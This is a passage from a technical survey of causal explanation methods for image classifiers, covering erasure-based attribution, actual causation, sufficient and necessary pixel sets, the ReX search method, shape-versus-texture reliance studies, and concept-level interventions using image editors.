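In the max classifier, erasing only the face or only the snow has an effect of 0, even though the score depends entirely on these two cues and erasing both lowers it from 1 to 0. In the min classifier, erasing either cue alone has an effect of 1, so the two effects add up to 2 although the whole score is only 1. The effect of erasing the face therefore depends on whether the snow is still visible. In the max classifier it is 0 while the snow is visible and 1 once the snow has been erased, and in the min classifier it is the reverse.

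Partial duplication is harder to spot. If the score is the maximum of the cues' values, with the face worth 0.9 and the snow 0.6, erasing the face lowers the score to 0.6. The analyst then records an effect of only 0.3 for the face, even though it alone set the original score.

Averaging over many combinations, as LIME does, detects both cues but hides the difference between the classifiers. If all four combinations occur equally often, the best linear fits are

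$$\max(A,B) \approx \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 B, \qquad \min(A,B) \approx -\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 B$$

The weights are the same in both cases, so a heat map of them would look identical whether a classifier needs one cue or two. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst has to look at the results for particular combinations.

### Causes of a particular event

The theory of actual causation deals with the same puzzle. It concerns what caused one particular event, such as last summer's forest fire, rather than what causes fires in general. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) starts from the "but-for" test used in law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The test fails when there is a backup. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would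 have shattered the bottle, but we still want to call her throw the cause.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an account that handles such cases in *Causes and Explanations*, and revised it more than once. In Halpern's 2015 version, a set of facts X is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There are some other facts (possibly none) such that, if they had stayed as they actually were while X was different, the outcome would not have happened.
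3. No smaller part of X meets these conditions.

In the bottle example, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, then the bottle would not have broken had Suzy not thrown.

A standard example in this literature has the same structure as the toy classifiers. Lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a match. If the fire needs both, it behaves like min, and the lightning and the match are each causes under every version of the definition. If either is enough, it behaves like max, and the answer depends on the version. The older versions let us suppose that nobody dropped the match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and the match is a cause by the same reasoning. The 2015 version lets us hold other facts fixed but not change them. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) spells out that neither event is then a cause by itself,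 and that the two together are the cause.

*What caused what?* (2017) objects that this arguably has the logic backwards, since the two events form a joint cause when one would have been enough, and are separate causes when the fire needed both. The objection is much weaker once we separate what would have had to be different to prevent the fire from what was enough to start it. Halpern and Pearl themselves distinguish causes from explanations. In the two-arsonist example in the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, each arsonist alone explains the fire when one match is enough. When the fire needs both matches, each arsonist is a cause, but isn't an explanation under reasonable assumptions about what the person asking already knows.

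### Exact definitions for pixels

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, apply this theory to photographs. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, extend it. Let $P$ be the set of all pixels, $c(x)$ the class with the highest score, and $x_S$ the image after erasing $S$, as before. Then $x_{P\setminus S}$ is the image in which only $S$ remains, and a set $S$ is

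$$\text{sufficient if } c(x_{P\setminus S}) = c(x), \qquad \text{necessary if } c(x_S) \neq c(x)$$

A sufficient explanation is a sufficient set that has no smaller sufficient set inside it, and a necessary explanation is the same for necessary sets. A complete explanation is both sufficient and necessary, and no smaller set inside it is both. For the toy classifiers the definitions give these sets:

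| | max(A, B) | min(A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient explanations | {face}, {snow} | {face, snow} |
| Necessary explanations | {face, snow} | {face}, {snow} |
| Complete explanation | {face, snow} | {face, snow} |

"Necessary" has a slightly unusual meaning here. The max classifier still works if either the face or the snow is erased, but not if both are, so only the pair is necessary. The complete explanation is the same set of pixels for both classifiers, so reporting only that set again hides the difference between them.

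Both kinds of set correspond to actual causes. A necessary explanation is an actual cause of the label in the intact photograph. Sufficient explanations correspond to causes in a completely erased image. Chockler and colleagues prove that, if the classifier gives this blank image a different label, a set of pixels is a sufficient explanation exactly when the erasure of those pixels is an actual cause of the blank image not receiving the original label.

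### What the definitions assume

The definitions allow each pixel only two states, its original value or the baseline value, so they do not cover changes such as making the wolf darker or the snow bluer.

They also assume that an analyst can set each pixel without changing the others. Painting over a cat's ear in a finished photograph doesn't change the eye nearby, even though seeing one makes the other very likely, because that correlation comes from the scene. Chockler and colleagues make this argument using photographs partly hidden by patches of colour, which are still valid images. The argument shows that the intervention is possible, but a photograph with 95% of its pixels erased may still resemble nothing in the training data, a separate problem that missingness bias makes worse.

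Finally, every result depends on the baseline. If the classifier gives the blank image the label in question, the sufficient explanation is the empty set, because the classifier needs no pixels to assign that label. This is more likely for some labels than others. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, regard these explanations as less informative for scans that a model classifies as free of tumours, since the label means that something is absent. For data other than photographs, a suitable explanation may not exist. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, show that for structured data such as graphs and strings, whether one exists depends on both the classifier and the rule for which parts one may select.

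A classifier is monotonic if a sufficient set of pixels stays sufficient when more of the original photograph is restored. For monotonic classifiers, every necessary set shares at least one pixel with every sufficient set, because destroying the prediction requires damaging every set that could support it. Real image classifiers are not monotonic. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that a ResNet-50 labels "ladybug", as it does the full photograph. Adding 10 or 20 more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both numbers) changed the label to a young newt. A sufficient set is therefore enough against one particular background, and an analyst cannot assume that it decides the label in the whole image.

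### How ReX searches for a sufficient set

ReX is the program that Chockler's team built to find small sufficient sets. It needs only the classifier's output, so it also works on systems whose weights are secret. It runs as follows:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier with different combinations of rectangles erased. Apart from the intact and blank images there are 14 combinations.
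3. Give each rectangle a responsibility of $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of rectangles in the smallest sufficient combination that includes it. A rectangle that preserves the label alone gets 1. Two rectangles that preserve it only as a pair get ½ each. A rectangle that belongs to no minimal combination gets 0.
4. Take the smallest combination that preserved the label, cut its rectangles into four again, and repeat. If the label needs two rectangles, cut up one while the other stays visible, then swap. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four have equal responsibility.
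5. Divide each rectangle's responsibility evenly among its pixels. Start again from a new random cut, 20 times by default, and average the results.
6. Rank the pixels by average responsibility. Beginning with a blank image, restore them in that order until the original label returns.

Step 3 follows the paper's definition and its worked example. The paper also describes the calculation as counting how many other rectangles have to be erased before erasing a given one changes the label. Under that rule, each cue in the toy max classifier gets ½ instead of the definition's 1, and each cue in the toy min classifier gets 1 instead of ½. Readers who treat a responsibility map as a measure of importance therefore need to know which rule produced it.

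The random restarts matter because a single cut can be uninformative. If it divides a centred object into quarters, all four rectangles may look equally responsible. In the paper's example, a person stands in front of the middle of a bus. The map is crude after one round, and after ten it has two peaks, one on either side of the person. After a hundred, most of the responsibility lies around the rear tyre, which is sufficient on its own. A second sufficient set includes the front tyre but also requires a sliver of the rear one.

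The final set is certain to be sufficient, because the classifier has just labelled it, but it may not be minimal. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels and therefore $2^{50176}$ possible sets. Checking that one of them is sufficient takes a single run, but checking that it is minimal means ruling out every smaller set inside it. Testing the removal of one pixel at a time is not enough, because classifiers are not monotonic, so a smaller set may work even when removing any single pixel fails. Chockler and colleagues prove that checking minimality is co-NP-complete. One smaller set that works refutes a claim of minimality, but no known method can confirm such a claim efficiently in every case. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for its own versions of the two problems, and solves relaxed versions instead.

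*DD-CAM* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee that is easier to check. It searches the network's feature maps or patch tokens for a set from which no single unit can be removed without changing the prediction. Removing two units together might still leave the prediction unchanged.

### How small the sets are

In the June 2026 journal version of the ReX paper, Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other methods on four collections of photographs. They ranked the pixels with each method and applied step 6 to every ranking. The table gives the average size of the sufficient set, as a share of the image, on ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from vision transformers.

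| Ranking method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| *RISE* | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |

ReX found the smallest sets for all three networks. Set size is a fair test of the search, though ReX is designed to find small sets. On the insertion test, LIME did slightly better than ReX with the vision transformer (0.73 against 0.69).

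A sufficient set only has to put the right label on top, and with 1,000 classes the top label can have a very low probability. In Kelly and Chockler's example, a ResNet-50 recognises a washbasin with a probability of 0.60, while the sufficient set gives the same label at 0.04. They also computed a complete explanation that had to give at least the original probability. It reached 0.76, and erasing it changed the label to "toilet seat". Matching the original probability took 82% of the image, because some of the remaining pixels lower the probability. Averaged over three networks and three datasets, ReX's sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image, but that is only how much the networks needed to give the same label. Sets that were complete and also matched the original probability covered about 53%.

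### Photographs with more than one sufficient set

Real photographs often behave like the max classifier. Chockler and colleagues show a starfish with four separate sufficient sets. ReX's ranking for the starfish scores very well on insertion (0.97) but poorly on deletion (0.32, where lower is better), because erasing the best set leaves the other three in place. A bison with a single point of interest gets a deletion score of 0.10. Chockler and colleagues conclude that deletion scores are a poor measure of quality, and the starfish does show that a sound ranking can score badly. But other methods beat ReX on deletion in most of the paper's comparisons, and one example can't show that duplicated evidence is always the reason.

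*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divides each image into a 7 by 7 grid and looks for the smallest groups of squares that preserve at least 90% of the original confidence when the rest is blank or heavily blurred. A follow-up, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), reports a search of this kind on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. About 30% had more than one such group, even though any two groups could share at most one square. The figure depends on the grid and the threshold, and a finer grid might separate groups that a coarse one merges. Still, duplicated evidence is common enough that when erasing a region of an ordinary photograph has no effect, this is weak evidence that the region is irrelevant.

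Looking for a second sufficient set can also expose an error that the first does not reveal. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) examined a photograph of a tennis player that a ResNet-50 labels "racket". Two sufficient sets included part of the racket, and the model's confidence was about 0.23 for each. A third contained only part of the player's shorts, and the confidence was 0.25. An analyst who stopped after the first set would have had no reason for concern, and one who erased only the shorts would probably have seen no change in the label.

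### Different networks, different pixels

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX to compare 15 networks, three from each of five families, on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. EVA is a vision transformer whose pretraining lets it grow to a billion weights or more, and Inception is an older convolutional design with filters of several sizes in each layer. Accuracy was measured on the 500 photographs that had labels.

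| Family | Average sufficient set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 5.0–8.1% of the image | 88–89% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89% |
| Vision transformer | 9.9–15.6% | 87–90% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.4–14.4% | 83–84% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80–84% |

Kelly and colleagues call the large networks with small sets "myopic" and suggest that they may be overfitting. They also offer a less worrying explanation, based on how ReX erases pixels. It fills them with zeros after normalisation, so practically every image it tests is out-of-distribution, and a network that copes well with such images will keep giving the same label until very little of the image is left. The accuracy figures fit this explanation better, since the networks with the smallest sets are among the most accurate. But a network that has learned the quirks of ImageNet could also be accurate on ImageNet. The size of the set also varies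 within a family of networks. The ResNet-50 in the 2026 comparison needed 3.3% of the image, far less than the ResNet-152 networks here, so the training procedure may matter as much as the design.

The sets were also in different places. For a photograph of a seashell, most networks needed pixels near the top of the shell, while a ResNet-152 needed a few in a completely different area. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two sets. It ranges from 0 for sets that share no pixels to 1 for identical sets. The average scores between the best networks of the five families ranged from 0.14 to 0.30.

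These numbers somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. A set covering 5% of the image and one covering 23% cannot score above about 0.36, even if the first lies entirely inside the second. Duplicated evidence exaggerates the disagreement further because the study compares only each network's top-ranked set, so two networks could accept the same two sets, rank them differently, and score 0. Still, the finding that networks differ does not depend on ReX or a grey filling. Trędowicz and colleagues, who use a blurred filling, also find that different designs often need different regions to preserve their outputs equally well.

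The sets were larger for misclassified photographs in all 15 networks. After allowing for differences between networks, the increase was about 2.6% of the image. This is statistically clear but small, and Kelly and colleagues doubt that it matters much in practice.

### Overinterpretation

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, studied CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and aeroplanes. They replaced pixels one at a time with the average value over all images, each time choosing the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least. On average, fewer than 5% of the pixels, or about 50, were sufficient for a confidence of 99%. The remaining pixels look like noise to a person, and Carter's team call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in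 such pixels.

A ResNet-18 was right 94.8% of the time when only the best 5% of each test image was kept, compared with 95.2% on full images. Four people who saw such images were right 19.2% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet, an Inception network needed about 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence, and many of these pixels lay near the image border. In a pizza image, they traced the plate and the table.

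This result could mean that the network relies on patterns that are meaningless to people. It could also come from testing on images unlike any in the training data, where a long search can find some set of dots that happens to produce a high score. Carter and colleagues tested the second possibility by training new networks only on the 5% images. These networks are familiar with such images, so high accuracy would mean that the dots contain real information about the class.

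| ResNet-18 trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 95.2% |
| Full images | Best 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Full images | Random 5% | 10.1% |
| Best 5% | Best 5% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.3% |

The 95.0% may reflect the positions of the chosen pixels rather than their colours. A network trained on full images chose the pixels, including those in the test images, to support its own prediction. Their positions could therefore reveal that prediction, much as a stencil cut in the shape of a cat reveals the cat whatever colour shows through. The new networks would then match the old one's accuracy, as they did. Training a network on the positions alone, with every chosen pixel the same colour, would help to separate the two explanations.

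The 51.3% accuracy is lower but easier to interpret, because no prediction influenced the choice of pixels. About 50 random pixels are enough for a trained network to be right about five times as often as it would be by guessing. CIFAR-10 photographs therefore contain sparse patterns that a network can learn and that people would struggle to use. However, the network was trained on such images and the four people were not.

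It is harder to establish whether a network trained on full images uses these patterns. Carter and colleagues took the best pixels for one ResNet-18 and gave them to a second ResNet-18, trained on the same data from a different random start. The second network was right only 25.8% of the time. They conclude that the data contain many different patterns and that each network learns its own. But accuracy would also be this low if the search had found quirks in how one network responds to unnatural images. The experiments also test only whether the pixels are sufficient, not whether they are necessary. In a full photograph the network may have plenty of other evidence, as the max classifier does, so removing those pixels might not change its label.

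The two teams' results also conflict on misclassified images. Carter's team found smaller sufficient sets when the network was wrong, and treat this as a sign that overinterpretation causes errors. Kelly's team found larger ones. The studies used different images, search methods and definitions of "sufficient". Carter's team require a fixed level of confidence, while Kelly's require only that the label keeps the highest score. Until someone varies these differences one at a time, the size of a sufficient set is not a dependable warning that a prediction is wrong.

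## From an image region to a visual property

Premise 3 of the pixel argument moves from an erased region to a visual property, such as the texture of a dog's fur. But erasing the dog's head removes its shape, texture, colour and position together, and any of these could have caused the effect, alone or in combination.

In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) encountered this problem with three networks that tell cats from dogs. They explained the networks' output for a photograph of a dog with LIME, a sliding grey window and several gradient methods, and the heat maps often marked the dog's head. The maps did not show whether the head's shape, the ears or the fur colour was responsible, even though the researchers had deliberately trained two of the networks on photographs in which fur colour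 indicated whether the animal was a cat or a dog.

To separate the properties, an analyst can replace the single erasure with several edits of the same region, each aimed at one property:

| Edit to the head | Mainly changes | Mainly keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Convert to greyscale | Colour | Shape, texture, position |
| Smooth the fur but keep the outlines | Texture | Shape, colour, position |
| Cut into squares and shuffle them | Shape | Texture, colour, position |
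| Move to another part of the picture | Position | Shape, texture, colour |

If greyscale barely changes the score and shuffling lowers it almost as much as erasing does, shape is a much better candidate than colour. If none of the edits has an effect, two properties may be duplicates, like the face and the snow in the max classifier, and the analyst needs to change them together. None of the edits changes only the property it targets. Shuffling also adds straight edges, and moving the head leaves a gap to fill. Such details can greatly affect the conclusions, as the long dispute over whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture shows.

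### Shape against texture

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues published an experiment that sets the two properties against each other. A style-transfer program, which repaints one image in the style of another, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with the skin of an elephant. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the details of the design. The test has 1,280 images in 16 classes, made from 160 sources of shape and 48 sources of texture. If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, then

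$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

and texture preference is 1 minus this. People mostly chose the shape. Networks trained on ImageNet more often chose the texture, and Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.77 for a ResNet-50. The experiment made it a common view that convolutional networks are biased towards texture.

The ratio leaves out every answer that matches neither object. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When the researchers let convolutional networks choose from all their classes, the networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, on average, so about three quarters of the answers matched neither. People had trouble too, with agreement of 0.73 about the shapes and only 0.29 about the textures, on a scale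 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add three objections in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The "texture" also includes colour and pieces of outline. It covers the background as well as the object, so a network that pools evidence from the whole picture receives more evidence of texture than of shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

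### Suppressing one property at a time

Burgert's team measured how much accuracy a network loses when one property of an otherwise ordinary photograph is weakened, rather than setting properties in conflict. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, the overall layout of the object, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly preserves edges. To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second.

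The table gives accuracy after each edit as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs. CLIP is a vision transformer that learned by matching images with captions.

| | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXt | 94 | 61 | 91 | 96 |
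| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without most of the fine texture, but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. The other ResNet-50 kept 62% without local shape, and since the two have the same architecture, the difference must come from training. But the researchers note that some modern training methods alter photographs in ways that resemble shuffling, so part of the difference may come from exposure to damaged pictures during training.

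The visual properties a classifier relies on also depend on the kind of images it was trained on. Burgert's team found that ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on colour, while those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Results from ImageNet are therefore a poor guide to what a skin lesion classifier relies on.

### Why the two tests can disagree

A network can appear texture-biased in the first experiment and shape-reliant in the second without contradiction. Suppose a classifier gives 2 points to the class whose shape it detects and 3 points to every class with the texture it detects. Cars and aeroplanes share a texture, painted metal, while elephants have their own.

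| Image | Car | Aeroplane | Elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Car without its texture | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Car without its shape | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Car with elephant skin | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Texture wins the conflict in the last row, so this classifier has a strong texture preference by the forced-choice measure. But removing texture from an ordinary photograph of a car does no harm, while removing shape leaves a tie between car and aeroplane. The forced choice measures which property wins when two properties point to different classes, whereas suppression measures how much the classifier needs a property when everything else still points to the right class. For an ordinary photograph of a dog, suppression comes closer to what premise 3 requires.

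### Matching the damage

Suppression also has a weakness, because the edits may differ in strength. Burgert's team measured how much texture and shape remained after their edits, with an untouched photograph scoring 1. The bilateral filter left texture at 0.52, whereas shuffling in a 6 by 6 grid cut shape to 0.18. Shuffling also reduced accuracy more, which might mean that networks rely more on shape, or just that shuffling was the stronger edit.

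Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the edits on a common scale. They describe every photograph with the same hand-designed measurements of its patterns, and calculate how well these separate the 16 categories. If $J$ is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, the damage done by an edit is

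$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{edited}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

An SDI of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before. Jiang's team then compared Gaussian blur, which weakens texture, with smooth warping, which distorts shape. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. This suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

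The matching may not be the only reason for the reversal. Jiang's team also changed the edits, and they list unmatched results for only one pair of settings. At those settings, four of the five networks had already lost more from blur than from warping (the ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping). Their blur also affected shape as well as texture, cutting one of the two shape measures to 0.57. The SDI depends on the chosen measurements. The researchers fitted the scale to the same 800 photographs on which they then used it, so the separation of the originals may be partly overfitting.

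Kim's team also report a new test that shows shape and texture in separate images. It scores a network by how high the correct class ranks among all its classes. The ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, almost an even balance. But the researchers picked ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture, and a different choice of classes could shift the balance.

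The debate is still open, and an analyst cannot settle premise 3 for a dog's head by citing what ImageNet networks generally use. The role of colour is the least disputed part. The networks in the studies by Burgert and Jiang kept between 86% and 99% of their accuracy on greyscale images. But these figures are averages over many photographs, and a particular prediction could still depend on colour.

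### The causal concept effect

Shape and texture are broad categories. An analyst often has a narrower property in mind, such as dark fur or the presence of a car, and wants to know how much it changes the output. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define this as a difference between two averages. Let $f(I)$ be the classifier's output for an image $I$, and let $C$ be 1 if the image has the property and 0 if it does not. Then

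$$\text{CaCE}(C,f) = \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\big]$$

The first term is the expected output after adding the property to every image, and the second is the expected output after removing it from every image. Here $g$ is the process that makes the images. One such process is pasting the same picture of a car into every photograph, and another is photographing streets with and without cars. The two can give different effects for the same classifier.

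The "do" matters because of confounding, which occurs when a property appears to affect the output only because it tends to occur with something else that does. In the example from Goyal and colleagues, the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in the training photographs, but the classifier has learned to recognise bicycles without using cars. To put numbers on this, suppose that half the photographs contain a car. Bicycles appear in 90% of the photographs with cars and 10% of those without. The classifier gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.9 when there is a bicycle and 0.1 when there isn't. Its average output is then

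$$0.9\times0.9 + 0.1\times0.1 = 0.82 \quad\text{with cars}, \qquad 0.1\times0.9 + 0.9\times0.1 = 0.18 \quad\text{without}$$

If the analyst edits the car out of a photograph and leaves the bicycle, the output stays at 0.9. The causal concept effect is therefore 0, even though the difference of 0.64 makes cars look very important.

Goyal's team show the same thing with images simple enough to edit perfectly. Each contains one bar, which the network classifies as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough data, the network learned to ignore colour. Switching a bar from red to green didn't change the network's prediction, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero. TCAV, which scores concepts by their directions in activation space, still gave colour a score of 1.0, probably because colour and orientation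 were so strongly correlated.

The definition assumes that someone can change one property without changing the others. This assumption fails when two properties exclude each other, because adding one removes the other. The average can also hide effects that cancel. If darker fur raises the "cat" score in half the photographs and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the causal concept effect is zero even though the network responds to fur colour in every photograph.

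### Changing a property gradually

Comparing two states of a property may not be enough either. Penzel and Denzler give the example of a young person whose hair changes from brown to grey and then to white. An age classifier may predict an older person as the hair turns grey, but predict a young one again once it is white, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown with white would show no effect.

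Their method therefore makes a series of edits to one photograph. An image-editing model receives an instruction such as "change the fur color to black" and a guidance scale, a number that sets how strongly the edit should follow the instruction. Raising the scale in small steps gives about 90 versions of a dog photograph in which the fur gradually darkens. The classifier labels each version, and the score is the average size of the change in its output per step:

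$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\nabla_X|\big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \big|\nabla_x F(I_x)\big|$$

where $I_x$ is the version with property value $x$, $F$ is the classifier's output and $n$ is the number of versions. A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by one percentage point per step on average. Because the formula uses absolute values, rises and falls do not cancel.

Random jitter in the output would also produce a high score, so the researchers add a shuffle test. They put the outputs in random order 10,000 times, recalculate the score each time, and call the original result significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffled scores are as extreme. For example, outputs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 change by 0.2 at each step, but in the order 0.5, 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 the average step is 0.55. A steady trend stands out because its steps are unusually small for the range it covers, while outputs that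 were already random look much the same after shuffling.

To check the method where the right answer is known, Penzel and Denzler trained one network on ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on the opposite combination. Accuracy on new photographs confirms that the bias took hold:

| Network trained on | All test photographs | Dark cats, light dogs | Light cats, dark dogs |
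|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 90.7% | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 69.4% | 93.9% | 45.8% |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 70.9% | 48.5% | 92.8% |

A network that used only fur colour would get almost every photograph wrong if the combination were reversed. The biased networks were still right nearly half the time, so fur colour is a major influence on them but not the only one.

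Penzel and Denzler darkened the fur of a light-coloured dog in a photograph for the final version of their work, *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2026). Both biased networks switched their predictions, while the unbiased network still predicted "dog", though its output moved towards "cat". The scores for this photograph separate the networks less clearly than the predicted labels do, at 0.0099 for the unbiased network and 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased ones. The gap was wider over all the test photographs of dark cats, where the average scores were 0.0015 for the unbiased network and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones.

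Darkening the background of the dog photograph instead gave scores between 0.00006 and 0.0006 and changed no labels. These tiny effects were all still statistically significant, because neighbouring versions of the photograph are so alike that even a slight drift in the output is smoother than a shuffled series. The shuffle test can therefore show that the output changed systematically during the edit, but an analyst must judge from the size of the change whether it matters. The test also cannot identify which property caused the change if the editor altered two at once.

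Penzel and Denzler then used the score to predict whether an edit of fur colour would change the label. It was right 84% and 82% of the time for the biased networks, while the best heat-map method, the sliding grey window, reached 68% and 67%. The comparison gives the new score an advantage because it uses the network's outputs during the edit, and those outputs determine whether the label changes. The researchers had to adapt the heat maps by measuring how much the edit changed each map. Using the score requires the analyst to name a property in advance, so it won't reveal one that nobody has thought of.

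### Changing a property with everything it causes

Some properties affect others. As people age, they are more likely to have grey hair and wear glasses. An analyst who asks how age affects a classifier could mean the effect of making a face older while keeping the hair and glasses unchanged, or the effect of age together with the other changes it causes. Causal researchers call these the direct effect and the total effect.

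Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, calculate both for a network that labels photographs of celebrities as young or old. Their framework combines the classifier with a generator that edits faces and a causal model of how the properties affect one another in the world. They report the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that adding a property would change the label to "old" for photographs that lack the property and that the classifier labels "young".

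| Change | Probability of "old" |
|---|---|
| Add glasses | 0.002 |
| Make the hair grey | 0.318 |
| Make the person old, hair and glasses unchanged | 0.966 |
| Make the person old, with the effects on hair and glasses | 0.972 |

Whether grey hair and glasses follow from age makes little difference here on average, but it matters a great deal for one woman in the study. When the generator aged only her face, the classifier still labelled her young, so the direct effect on the label was zero. When the generator also gave her grey hair or glasses, the classifier labelled her old. The total effect was 0.121, which reflects the probability, under the causal model, that ageing would give her grey hair, glasses or both.

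Bjøru and colleagues prefer the total effect because the direct effect depends on which properties the analyst lists separately, even when the classifier stays the same. If the list contains only age, all of its influence counts as direct. If the list also contains wrinkles, hair, glasses and every other visible sign of age, the direct effect of age falls to zero because all of its influence passes through those signs.

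For premise 3, though, an analyst needs to know what the network responds to, and the total effect of age doesn't separate the effect of wrinkles from that of grey hair. It also mixes facts about the classifier with assumptions about the world. In the framework's example, a language model helped choose the direction of causes. The fitted causal model implies that about three quarters of people will never go grey, because few of the celebrities in the dataset have grey hair. With a more realistic figure, the total effect for the woman would probably be larger, even though the classifier had not changed. The total effect is more useful for predicting how a classifier will treat people as they age.

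### Errors that an image editor adds

The methods for fur colour and age use a second network to produce the edited images. Their results therefore depend on two models, as they do when inpainting is the baseline, and the editing network can fail in several ways.

An image editor may change the wrong thing. When Penzel and Denzler used one to alter the background and keep the fur unchanged, it sometimes altered the animal and left the background almost as it was. In another case, it changed the background correctly but replaced the animal with a different subject. The researchers switched to a simple program that darkens or brightens pixels near the edges of the picture. Even this program could affect the animal, which may be why the unbiased network labelled some of the edited dogs as cats.

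An editor may also render a property badly. Bjøru's team found that its images of grey hair were worse than the others, presumably because the training data contained few examples. The team accepts that this may have contributed to a change in the classifier's label. The classifier could have been reacting to the image looking odd, much as a ResNet-50 reacts to black squares.

A less obvious error is a change to a property that the analyst meant to keep fixed. The generator used by Bjøru's team has only two age settings, young and old. If told to add glasses but keep the person young, it may also make the face of someone near the boundary between the two look younger. If the classifier had mislabelled the original photograph, this small shift in age can be enough to change the label, and the analyst will wrongly attribute the new label to the glasses.

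Correlations in the data can also bias the editor. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator can learn to add cars whenever it is asked for bicycles, which would bring back the confounding that the intervention was meant to remove. The risk is greatest when the classifier and the editor were trained on the same photographs, as in the study of celebrities, because both may have learned the same accidental correlation.

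Looking at the edited images catches a replaced animal, but probably not a slight change in age or a faint trace of the editing process. An analyst can estimate such side effects by running the photograph through the editor with all its properties set to their original values. If $x_{\text{grey}}$ is the version with grey hair and $x_{\text{same}}$ is this unchanged version, then

$$z_k(x_{\text{grey}}) - z_k(x_{\text{same}})$$

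removes whatever the editor does to every picture. It does not remove errors that occur only when the editor makes hair grey.

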